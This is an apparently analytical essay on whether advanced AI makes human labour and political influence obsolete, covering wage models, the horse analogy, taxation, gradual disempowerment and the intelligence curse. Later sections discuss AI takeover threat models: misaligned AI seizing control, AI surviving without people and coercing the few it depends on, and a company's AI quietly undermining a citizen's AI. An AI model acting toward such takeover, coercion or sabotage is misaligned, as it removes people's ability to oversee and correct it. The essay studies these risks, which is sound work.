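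Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics on Substack, argues that AGI won't make human labour worthless. He points out that workers have received 50% to 60% of total output for at least 200 years, although machines have taken over almost everything people did in 1800. As machines made some goods cheaper, people spent the savings on other goods, and companies invested in equipment that made the remaining workers more productive. He also notes that over the past three centuries, growing populations and better transport have put each worker in competition with millions of more capable people, yet unskilled workers' incomes still rose.

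Matthew Barnett takes the opposite view in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He treats AGI as a huge increase in the number of workers and uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

Here L is labour, including AI, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land or anything else that investment can't increase, and A is the level of technology (not Restrepo's A). The exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. Suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, and AI makes the supply of labour 100 times as large:

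| Capital | Land | Technology | Wage compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | 16% |
| 100 times as much | Unchanged | Unchanged | 63% |
| 100 times as much | 100 times as much | Unchanged | 100% |
| 100 times as much | Unchanged | Twice as productive | 126% |

The first row shows Barnett's short-term worry that the number of AI workers could grow faster than the equipment and infrastructure that make labour productive. The world's computing power doubles every few years, but doubling the American railway network would take far longer. In the second row, investment has caught up, but everyone is competing for the same land. The last row shows the optimists' case, in which better technology more than makes up for the shortage of land.

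Barnett thinks the last row could apply for many years after AGI arrives, since AI would also speed up research. But he doesn't think technology can improve forever. Even 1% growth a year for 30,000 years would make the economy about 10¹²⁹ times as productive, a number far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding AI workers lowers wages. If all workers were human, wages could not stay below subsistence, because workers would starve and labour would become scarce again. AI removes this lower limit because it can keep working for the cost of its energy.

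Korinek and Suh get similar results when they extend their model. With a fixed resource that has a 10% share of the economy, wages peak after about ten years and then decline, even in their business-as-usual case. When AI also automates research, wages can keep rising after a collapse, because each hour of work produces more and more. They do not combine the two effects in one model, so their results don't show which effect would be stronger.

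Tabarrok replied that Barnett had treated AI and people as perfect substitutes. In economics, this means one can replace the other at the same rate in every task. If an AI can do the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists, it is not a perfect substitute, and each person who takes over economics work frees AI time for programming. More AI then makes each person more productive in physical terms.

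People's wages can be very low even if AI is not a perfect substitute for them. In the cook's case, the AI is 100 times as good as a person at writing reports but only 10 times as good at cooking, yet the cook still earns 10 cents an hour when an hour of AI work costs $1. Tabarrok agrees that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee anyone enough to eat, and writes that the goods people can make may become so abundant that their prices fall by more than people's productivity rises. His optimism depends on better technology, more investment, and new demand for things that people make. He worries most about a future with fairly expensive robots of roughly human intelligence, which could replace many workers without producing the scientific advances that would make the remaining workers more productive.

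The two therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both accept that wages could rise after AGI and that no economic law prevents them from falling. Barnett puts the chance that wages crash below subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125, after allowing for regulation and for buyers who prefer people. These figures are guesses, not results from a model. Even so, Barnett, one of the best-known pessimists, thinks people will probably still be able to live on their wages in 2045, eleven years after the forecast decade ends.

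### What happened to horses

Horses are the standard example of workers whose labour stopped paying for their upkeep. The economist Wassily Leontief was using the comparison by 1966. He developed it in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints. Leontief wrote that computers would diminish the role of human labour in the same way that tractors had first diminished and then eliminated that of horses. Lower wages would only delay this, just as smaller rations of oats could only have delayed the switch to tractors, because tractors would keep improving and a horse needs a minimum amount of food.

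For most of the industrial age, people who predicted the end of the working horse were wrong. In early 1830, 29 horse-drawn coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester. By 1833 competition from the railway had left only one. But railways also created work for horses, because passengers and goods still had to reach the stations. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

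The petrol engine replaced horses in nearly all their work, but it took decades. The tractors of the 1900s were enormous and could plough a field but not work among growing crops. A 1915 tractor sales booklet assured farmers that they would always need some horses for light jobs. The Farmall, the first general-purpose tractor, appeared in 1924 and could work between the rows. In 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. By 1960 most of the horses were gone.

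Machines created more work for horses for a century, but that trend was a poor guide to what happened once one machine could do almost all their tasks. The same reasoning weakens Tabarrok's appeal to 200 years of steady wage shares. Current AI still resembles the early tractors, because it does some tasks very well and others badly. If the comparison holds, AI could raise demand for human work for years before reducing it, and employment figures from the first period would be of little use for predicting the second.

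The price of hay complicates the comparison between horses and people. It fell by half between 1910 and 1930, partly because fewer horses were eating it, so a horse's work had to be worth less to cover its feed. Most horses were still replaced, probably because their other costs, such as stables, veterinary care and the farmer's time, did not fall as much. For people, the prices to watch would be those of housing, medical care and land, because AI could make written reports cheap without making rent affordable.

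Leontief's own timing was poor. In 1982 he saw reasons to believe that labour would not remain the "principal factor of production" (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2016). American unemployment, which was above 10% that year, has mostly been far lower since, and typical wages have not fallen after inflation. His record is a good reason to distrust anyone who puts a date on the end of human labour. But the computers of 1982 could do very little of what people did, so his record is hardly a test of what would happen if computers could do all of it.

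Unlike horses, people can also own capital, vote and buy things. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, consider ownership a critical difference, since a person with savings to invest or spend remains economically important even without a job. Workers without savings lack this advantage, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee concede, in a passage of the article that DeLong (2015) quotes in *Must-Read*, that ownership has always been very unequal and has recently become more so.

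Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, relied more on voting. He pointed out that people "are not horses" because they can reason and, in a democracy, vote. In the 1983 chapter he joked that if horses could have joined a political party, Congress could have kept 20 million of them at pasture and charged it to the defence budget. Voters who lose their wages can likewise demand an income, as long as their votes still count.

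Buying matters because it creates demand for human work. The money that tractors saved went to consumers, who didn't spend it on anything a horse could supply. Tabarrok expects people who grow rich from AI to spend much of their new income on goods and services from other people. Whether they do depends on how many of those goods and services they would rather get from a machine.

### Work for which buyers prefer a person

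The economist Daniel Susskind asks what paid work would remain if machines could do every economically useful task more productively than people. He gives three possible reasons why some might. The first is comparative advantage, though he agrees that it doesn't determine how much that work would pay. The second is that buyers may prefer a person, and the third is that they may think it morally right for a person to do the job.

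People have several reasons to prefer human work. They value some objects because a person made them by hand, such as a tailored suit or the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel. They enjoy watching others test the limits of human ability, which is why chess players still have an audience. Some people also want whoever cares for them to feel their suffering too. AI can already recognise emotions, in some cases better than people can, but Susskind sees no sign that it feels them. A dying patient who wants company may therefore not accept a machine, however well it speaks.

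He also warns against overestimating this demand. Many clients only want a correct tax return or diagnosis, even though accountants and doctors often describe personal contact as an essential part of their work. Shoppers accepted automated checkouts although they lost a friendly cashier. Restrepo goes further and imagines an AI therapist that equals the best in the world, never tires and is available at any hour. He suggests that few people would insist on a human one. Thompson and colleagues reply that some work, such as sport, can't be automated at all, because spectators value human struggle and computing power can't supply it.

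People raise moral objections to machines doing work such as sentencing criminals or deciding to fire a weapon. Susskind thinks these objections will last only if people would still object to a machine that did the work much better. Someone who wants a human judge because human judges are fairer would have no reason to object once an AI was fairer, but someone who believes that only a fellow human being has the right to judge another could still object. People could also come to prefer work done by machines, for example if audiences admired music because a machine composed it.

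Even a weak preference for human work could support a lot of employment in a very rich economy. Suppose AI makes total output ten times as large and buyers spend 5% of it on human work. That 5% would equal half of today's output, which is about what workers receive now. Total wages could therefore stay about the same even if workers' share of income fell from more than half to 5%.

The total does not show how the money is divided, though. Where buyers value human achievement, a few people tend to earn a lot, and most amateur chess players earn nothing from chess. Care and companionship would spread the money more widely, because one person can look after only a few others at a time. The conclusion that wages will fall below subsistence for everyone therefore seems too strong as long as rich buyers still want human company, but wages could fall that far for many people.

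### Low wages and low incomes

Even if wages collapse, people need not become poor. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off while pushing wages down, possibly below subsistence. They point out that people also earn money from investments. They wrote the essay for Erdil's start-up, Mechanize, so they have a commercial interest in reassuring readers, but the two predictions are compatible.

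A small economy shows how. Suppose 100 people produce $10 million worth of goods a year and wages make up 60% of that, so each earns $60,000 from work. AI then raises output to $100 million, and wages fall to 5% of it:

| Yearly income per person | Before AI | After AI | After AI, with a 10% tax on capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | $60,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Equal payment from the tax | None | None | $95,000 |
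| Total for someone who owns nothing | $60,000 | $50,000 | $145,000 |

Without a tax on the owners' income, a person who owns nothing becomes poorer in an economy ten times as rich. If a tax takes a tenth of that income and shares it equally, the person's income is more than double what it was before, and the owners still keep more than twenty times what capital used to earn. If wages fell to zero and all income went to capital, the payment alone would be $100,000. What happens to people without savings therefore depends much more on the tax than on the exact level of wages.

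The calculation assumes that the tax doesn't discourage investment or drive it abroad, and that prices stay the same. Land prices are the most likely to rise, because richer owners and new data centres would bid for the same sites. Current tax systems are also a poor starting point, because they rely heavily on wages, which would shrink just as more people needed support.

Restrepo suggests either paying everyone an income from taxes or treating computing power as a public resource, like land or minerals, and sharing its returns. The second approach would give people a claim on the profits before they reached private owners. Leontief preferred to share out the remaining work. The average working week in American manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s and then stopped falling. He wanted it to become shorter again, with the government topping up people's pay. In the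 1983 chapter, he argued against raising hourly wages to make up for the shorter hours, because more expensive labour would give employers another reason to buy machines.

All of these schemes work within one country, but the owners of AI may live in another. In the chapter that Fabius Maximus reprints, Leontief expected poorer countries to lose the advantage of low wages as factories automated, and industries to move back to rich countries. A government can tax the data centres on its territory and the shares its citizens own. A country with few data centres or shares would lose its wages and have little to tax, so its people would depend on what foreign voters and companies chose to give them.

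## The argument that people will lose control of decisions

People who live on taxes or dividends because machines do the work need some influence over the governments and companies that pay them. According to the political argument for obsolescence, they would lose it:

1. Companies, armies and governments that rely on AI will outcompete those that rely on people.
2. People will therefore stop making the important decisions.
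3. Institutions that no longer need people's work, taxes or consent will stop serving them.

People would then be disempowered, meaning they could no longer influence the decisions and institutions that govern their lives. This could happen even in a rich society that pays everyone a generous income. A country could also let AI run its army, hospitals and budget and still treat its citizens well, in which case the argument's first two steps would be true and the third false.

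### The obsolescence regime

In *What we're doing here* (2023), Cotra considers a possible future, which she calls the "obsolescence regime", in which AI makes all the most important decisions. In this regime, anyone who refuses to rely on AI becomes uncompetitive, so people stop relying on their own judgement even without a ban. A company whose directors insist on their own strategy loses customers to one that follows its AI's advice, and a general who plans a battle himself loses to an army whose AI planned it in seconds.

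Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that having people check all of an AI's work slows progress, while relying on the AI without checking gives it the power to take over. Suppose an AI drafts a supply contract in a minute and a manager needs an hour to check it. If she checks every contract, her firm can sign eight in a working day. If she checks one in twenty, it can sign 160, but nobody at the firm has read 152 of them. Cotra considers it crucial to find methods that would justify relying on the AI's work, since people could then delegate without risking a takeover.

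Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, describe how AI could replace the staff of a large office-based company. They imagine an AI that does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. The company first hires fewer juniors, then lays off those it has, and then lays off managers level by level until only the top executives are left. At a few companies, the board finally replaces the executives too, because an AI can keep track of everything the company does, unlike a chief executive. Drago and Laine call this last stage their most speculative, and think that taste, local knowledge and long-range planning might keep human chief executives ahead for years. The fall in hiring of young Americans fits the first stage, though AI may not be its main cause.

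*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* presents a mathematical model of firms that let AI choose their business models. It considers what happens if the AI stops finding new strategies while profits stay high. People might then be able to improve matters a great deal, but a board that could still overrule the AI might have little incentive to do so while the firm is profitable.

Attitudes could also change. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick quotes the philosopher Langdon Winner's warning that once a technology is entrenched, people dismiss those who can't accept its demands as "dreamers and fools".

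Cotra's argument is strongest where rivals can quickly punish a slow decision, as in financial trading or war. Public bodies such as courts and tax offices don't lose work to faster rivals, so they could keep people in charge for as long as voters were willing to pay for it. But officials might stop using their own judgement even without competition, because a minister who overrules the AI and turns out to be wrong may lose her job, whereas she has an excuse if she followed its advice.

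### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from single organisations to whole societies in their 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment". *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, credits them with introducing the concept of gradual disempowerment and says they contrast it with the sudden loss of control in older accounts of AI catastrophe.

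Kulveit and colleagues argue that people influence the economy, culture and the state deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems can't function unless people take part. An employer who treats staff badly enough will struggle to hire, and a government that impoverishes its taxpayers will lose revenue. Both kinds of influence weaken as AI replaces human labour and thinking. Where an institution's incentives already conflict with what people want, AI may also pursue those incentives more aggressively than people would.

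Losing control in one area can cause people to lose it in another. Suppose AI takes over most office work in a country. Households have less to spend, so companies care less about what households want. The companies that own the AI also use it to produce most of the news and entertainment, which present further automation as natural and desirable. Parliament then passes laws that speed up automation, and households have even less to spend. Nobody has to intend this outcome, and each decision may look sensible to the person who makes it.

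The argument compares a future with AI to a past in which institutions served people partly because they depended on them. TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* gives a short version of Drago and Laine's argument, in which workers won higher wages and the 40-hour week because the economy could not run without them.

In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher adds that employees sometimes refuse to do something illegal or tell the public about it, and that most soldiers would refuse an order to fire on civilians. A fully automated company or army would have no such employees or soldiers. These protections are easy to overlook because they depend mostly on people's consciences and appear in no constitution. A government could therefore remove them by buying software, without any debate about citizens' rights.

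Kulveit and colleagues' boldest claim is that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible. *Why do we need social singularity?* points out that the gradual scenarios assume that AI progress continues without interruption. That assumption is doubtful because people who are losing their jobs and influence might strike, riot or elect a government that restricts AI. The loss would become permanent only if they lost the ability to stop the process before enough of them wanted to. This is possible if every step is small and popular, but a slow process also gives people more time to object than a sudden one.

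### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine concentrate on incentives. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten the powerful, through votes or revolt. A state that relies on income tax gains from building schools, because educated citizens earn more. If the money came from AI instead, schools would bring in no extra revenue.

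They compare this with the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A government that can fund itself by selling natural resources has little reason to invest in its people, because it doesn't depend on taxing them. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has untapped minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, yet 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

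Drago and Laine expect the "intelligence curse" to be stronger than the resource curse. Oil runs out, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need people as officials and soldiers. AI would not run out, and with robots it could do those jobs too. They also reject the reply that some jobs are safe because people want a human to do them. Most parents would probably prefer a human teacher, but that preference creates no jobs if governments stop funding schools and parents have no money to pay teachers.

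Oil wealth does not always leave a country's people badly off. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and in each the same autocrat had held power since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, below the Middle East average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in extreme poverty.

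Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by the threats that rulers face. In their account, rulers try to keep as much money as they can, but spend on welfare when they think it will help them stay in power. This makes Oman a less comforting example, because its ruler still had to worry about a revolt even though its people didn't have to earn the money. A ruler with an army of loyal machines would have less to fear from a revolt, and so less reason to spend on welfare.

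Norway is a more hopeful case. Drago and Laine report that it gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, while the Congo gets about a third from mining. The two states treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine suggest that the intelligence curse will be taking hold when other states' revenues look like those of resource-rich countries, but this measure could not show on its own whether citizens were losing out. Norway has far more money per person than the Congo, and it was already a democracy when it discovered its oil in 1969. Today's rich democracies would start from a similar position.

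Even Norway is an imperfect test, because Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army.

Whether citizens would keep their rights depends largely on why states began to treat people better over the past few centuries. Drago and Laine give three reasons: moral and political ideas from the Enlightenment, greater wealth and better technology, and the incentives they think AI will remove. AI would increase wealth, and its effect on ideas is hard to predict. If ideas were the main reason, citizens could keep their rights after becoming economically useless. Drago and Laine don't measure how much each reason contributed, so their comparison shows that the danger is real but not how large it is.

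### AI takeover and seizure of power

Daniel Kokotajlo describes two faster ways for people to lose control. One is a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended. In the first ending of his AI 2027 scenario, the developers wrongly believe they have solved this problem and discover their mistake too late. The other way is a seizure of power by the few people who control AI that does exactly what they want.

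In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he expects power to become so concentrated because large data centres and training runs have big advantages over small ones. He therefore expects one to five companies to run one to three leading AIs each, in about a million copies. The values of roughly ten minds would then determine what armies of robots do and what people hear from their phones. If nobody knew how to set those values, the outcome would depend on whatever goals the AIs happened to have. If companies did know how, between one and a hundred people might choose the values. He said that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans", whereas past dictators needed people to fill their armies and run their factories.

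| Route | Who decides afterwards | Does any person have to want it? | Would reliably aligned AI prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | AI systems and institutions that citizens no longer influence | No | Not by itself |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | The AI | No | Yes |
| Seizure of power | A few people | Yes | No, and it could help them |

Research that makes AI more obedient reduces the risk that AI will take over, but it can increase the risk that people will use AI to do so. A company could solve the technical problems of controlling its AI and still leave everyone else dependent on its chief executive's good intentions.

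The speed of AI progress affects which route is more likely. Kokotajlo expects companies to automate AI research first, so most people would still be doing their jobs much as before when superintelligence appeared, and gradual disempowerment would hardly have begun. If AI instead spreads slowly through the economy, institutions have decades to stop depending on people. The routes can also combine, because a society that already leaves most decisions to AI would find it harder to notice or resist a takeover.

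### AI that could survive without people

An AI that killed everyone while it still needed people to run its power stations would destroy itself too. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposed a milestone for the end of this dependence. AI is self-sufficient once AI systems and the robots, factories and power stations that support them could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every person suddenly died.

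Such a population would have to repair power lines, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and then chips, and build the buildings that house the chips. An AI that knew how to do all this would still not be self-sufficient if people ran the power stations and no robots were available to replace them. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their work as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. In January 2026 she wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and would more likely than not exist within ten.

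Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagrees with Cotra's forecast. In their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median was 50 years, with a 10% to 20% chance that it never arrives.

Lee thinks today's humanoid robots have inadequate bodies. They can dance, but they struggle to pick things up without crushing them, because their hands have far less touch and control than human hands. They also use too much energy and break too often, while a human body can work for decades and heals itself. Cotra thinks their main weakness is their software, as it was for self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could make existing designs useful quite suddenly.

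Lee's caution comes from reporting on simpler machines. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch, and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The robots worked well, but they still haven't spread everywhere. He suspects that repairs, human supervision and low profits held them back.

Cotra and Lee disagree less about manufacturing. Suppose companies make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and output doubles every year. The total passes 10 million after ten years, 100 million in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth. Cotra thinks millions of bodies could support a reasonably large AI population, so ten years might be enough. Lee thinks 100 million to a billion cheap, reliable robots would be needed, and estimates that making them would take 10 to 20 years from a good prototype. The same growth rate fits both forecasts.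 They disagree mainly about whether a good enough prototype exists, and therefore whether the years of doubling have begun.

Durability could greatly change the result. In the tenth year of this example, companies would make about 5 million robots. About 5 million would be in service if each lasted a year, but fewer than 100,000 if each lasted a week and nobody could repair it.

The tacit knowledge of skilled workers is another obstacle. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but their machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which setting stops a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on this knowledge, since automating such work would be profitable. An AI that learned quickly could also read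 the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee isn't sure that automating the factories would pay so well. It would save wages, but he doubts that labor limits production.

**Supply chains.** Chips and power stations need parts and materials from most of the economy, and the companies that make those have their own suppliers. Lee expects robots to do 99% of many jobs and people to do the rest. Those people would have to be in the right places, because a worker in Taiwan can't free a jammed machine at a mine in Chile. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn many jobs at once, as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together, so companies would not have to automate each job separately.

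She guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI. If the number fell to a few thousand, an AI would have to coerce or persuade only those few. Lee thinks the number will stay much higher, but he accepts that AI could direct a whole society through workers who wore cameras and earpieces and did as it told them. He thinks this would be theoretically possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people can, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. People could therefore become obsolete as decision-makers while the economy still depended on their physical work.

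Events over the next two or three years could change both forecasts. Cotra would expect a later date if general-purpose robots stopped improving or if AI and robots failed to take over more of the work of producing chips and electricity. She would like someone to map every step of that work and record how many people it needs each year. Lee would expect an earlier date if the number of humanoid robots rose rapidly and they became cheap and easy to repair, even if their hands were still poor. The spread of specialised factory robots would not persuade him, because he thinks they will continue to need people beside them. Cotra would count those robots as progress, which could strengthen her forecast.

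Kokotajlo expects a much faster build-up because he assumes superintelligence comes first. He notes that American car factories switched to making aircraft in the Second World War, and guesses that superintelligent managers could transform an economy about five times as fast. AI companies would begin by hiring millions of people and guiding them through their phones. He also points out that grass doubles in a few weeks, so a robot economy could in principle do the same. The grass example shows that physics allows very fast growth, but not that anyone, including a superintelligence, could soon design machines that multiply that quickly. Cotra also thinks superintelligent AI might invent tiny self-copying machines and skip the large robots. She and Lee disagree about how quickly it could do so, and no trend in robot production would settle that.

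### Law and property without economic need

Critics of the third premise can reply that people keep many rights without being useful to anyone powerful. Democracies protect people too ill to work who will never pay much tax, and courts protect the savings of pensioners. The owners of AI companies would need courts to protect their shares, so they would have a reason to keep the legal system working. If ordinary people owned shares in AI too, an attack on their property might make every other owner nervous.

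This reply is good evidence that neglect does not follow automatically, but the evidence comes from societies that still need workers. Laws also have to be enforced, and if police and soldiers were machines that obeyed a few people, nobody could enforce a court order against those people. Legal protection is therefore more likely to last if citizens secure it while the state still needs them, and if it covers who may command the machines as well as who receives the money.

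### Human authority over more capable systems

People often have authority over others who know more than they do. A patient can refuse an operation that every surgeon recommends, and an elected minister can dismiss a general. Being better at a job doesn't give anyone the right to decide whether it should be done. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, think more and more human jobs will consist of controlling AI.

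The person in charge can use this authority only if they can find out what is happening and enforce a refusal. A minister can ask a second general for advice, but she gains little by asking a second copy of the same AI. She also needs a way to run the army without the AI. If nobody has practised doing so for twenty years, she may be unable to use her right to switch it off.

Competition is the harder problem, because a company that often overrules its AI may lose to one that doesn't. A law that required every company to keep people in charge of certain decisions would remove this disadvantage at home, but it would not bind companies or armies abroad. In the tabletop exercises for AI 2027, the players usually wanted an agreement to limit AI but feared that the other side would cheat.

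Kokotajlo therefore favours research into hardware that would let countries check one another's chips. Locating the chips and seeing whether they are switched on would be relatively easy. Telling whether they were training a forbidden AI or just running a permitted one would be harder, especially without exposing state secrets. Without such checks, governments would have to shut down one another's data centres and send inspectors to confirm that the chips were not running. The case that people can keep lasting authority is therefore strong inside a country that wants them to, but between rival countries it depends partly on technology that nobody has finished developing.

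### AI that works for citizens

AI could also give ordinary people more power. Someone who can't afford a lawyer could have an AI read a 900-page planning proposal overnight, find the paragraph that affects her street and draft an objection. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes people more productive, and later AI that is loyal to individual users. They also want stronger democratic institutions and better defences against disasters caused by AI, because fear of them gives governments a reason to centralise control.

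Drago co-founded Workshop Labs to build models aligned with their users. According to MATS's *Luke Drago*, the company has since joined Thinking Machines, another AI developer, where he now works. One start-up is a poor test of the idea, but Kokotajlo's point about the advantages of size suggests why small developers may struggle to stay independent.

Kokotajlo thinks it is more realistic to accept that a few AIs will dominate, and to let everyone vote on those AIs' values. He would also give each person an AI representative to negotiate with the other representatives. He prefers this to an AI that maximises total well-being, which might sacrifice 49% of people to benefit the other 51%. Under his proposal, people would have a right to the truth about who holds power, so that leaders could not use AI to deceive them.

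A personal AI helps only if it is loyal to its user. If one company runs both the citizen's AI and the government's, it could quietly weaken the citizen's. The government's AI could also have more computing power, just as a rich company can hire more lawyers than a tenant. And if a government no longer has any reason to listen to someone, even a perfectly loyal AI can only argue and negotiate for them. This reply therefore works best alongside votes and laws that still have force, which loyal AI could help people defend.

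### Estimates of catastrophe

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, and the mean was about 18% because a minority gave much higher figures.

The wording covers very different futures. One respondent might be thinking of an AI that kills everyone, and another of people who live comfortably but can never again change how the world is run. A third might consider that second future bad but not "similarly" severe, and leave it out. The wording would not cover ministers who follow AI advice but could still reject it, because their loss of influence is neither permanent nor severe. The 10% therefore can't be divided into a chance of extinction and a chance of disempowerment, and it doesn't show how likely the milder forms are. The respondents are also experts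 on AI, while several steps of the political argument concern how governments and armies behave.

Kokotajlo is far more pessimistic. In 2025 he put the chance of a good outcome at about 25% to 30%, but warned against taking the number very seriously because he had not worked out the probabilities of all the alternatives.

Elon Musk predicted in 2026 that AI would be in charge of the world by 2036, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Believes Humans Will Lose Control In A Decade*. He put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, but still hoped for "abundance for all". His extinction estimate is more pessimistic than the researchers' similar figures, because their question also covered outcomes in which people survive but lose power.

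Musk's date is almost the same as the one by which Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not, but they are predicting different things. AI could run the world while still needing people to repair its power stations, or it could be able to survive without people while still obeying their every instruction. Musk's previous dates for AI have proved too early.

The phrase "in charge" makes Musk's prediction too vague to score. If ministers in 2036 sign whatever their AI recommends, Musk could say he was right, and his critics could reply that the ministers were free to refuse. A clearer prediction would be that by the end of 2036 no national government will be able to shut down the most capable AI systems on its territory.
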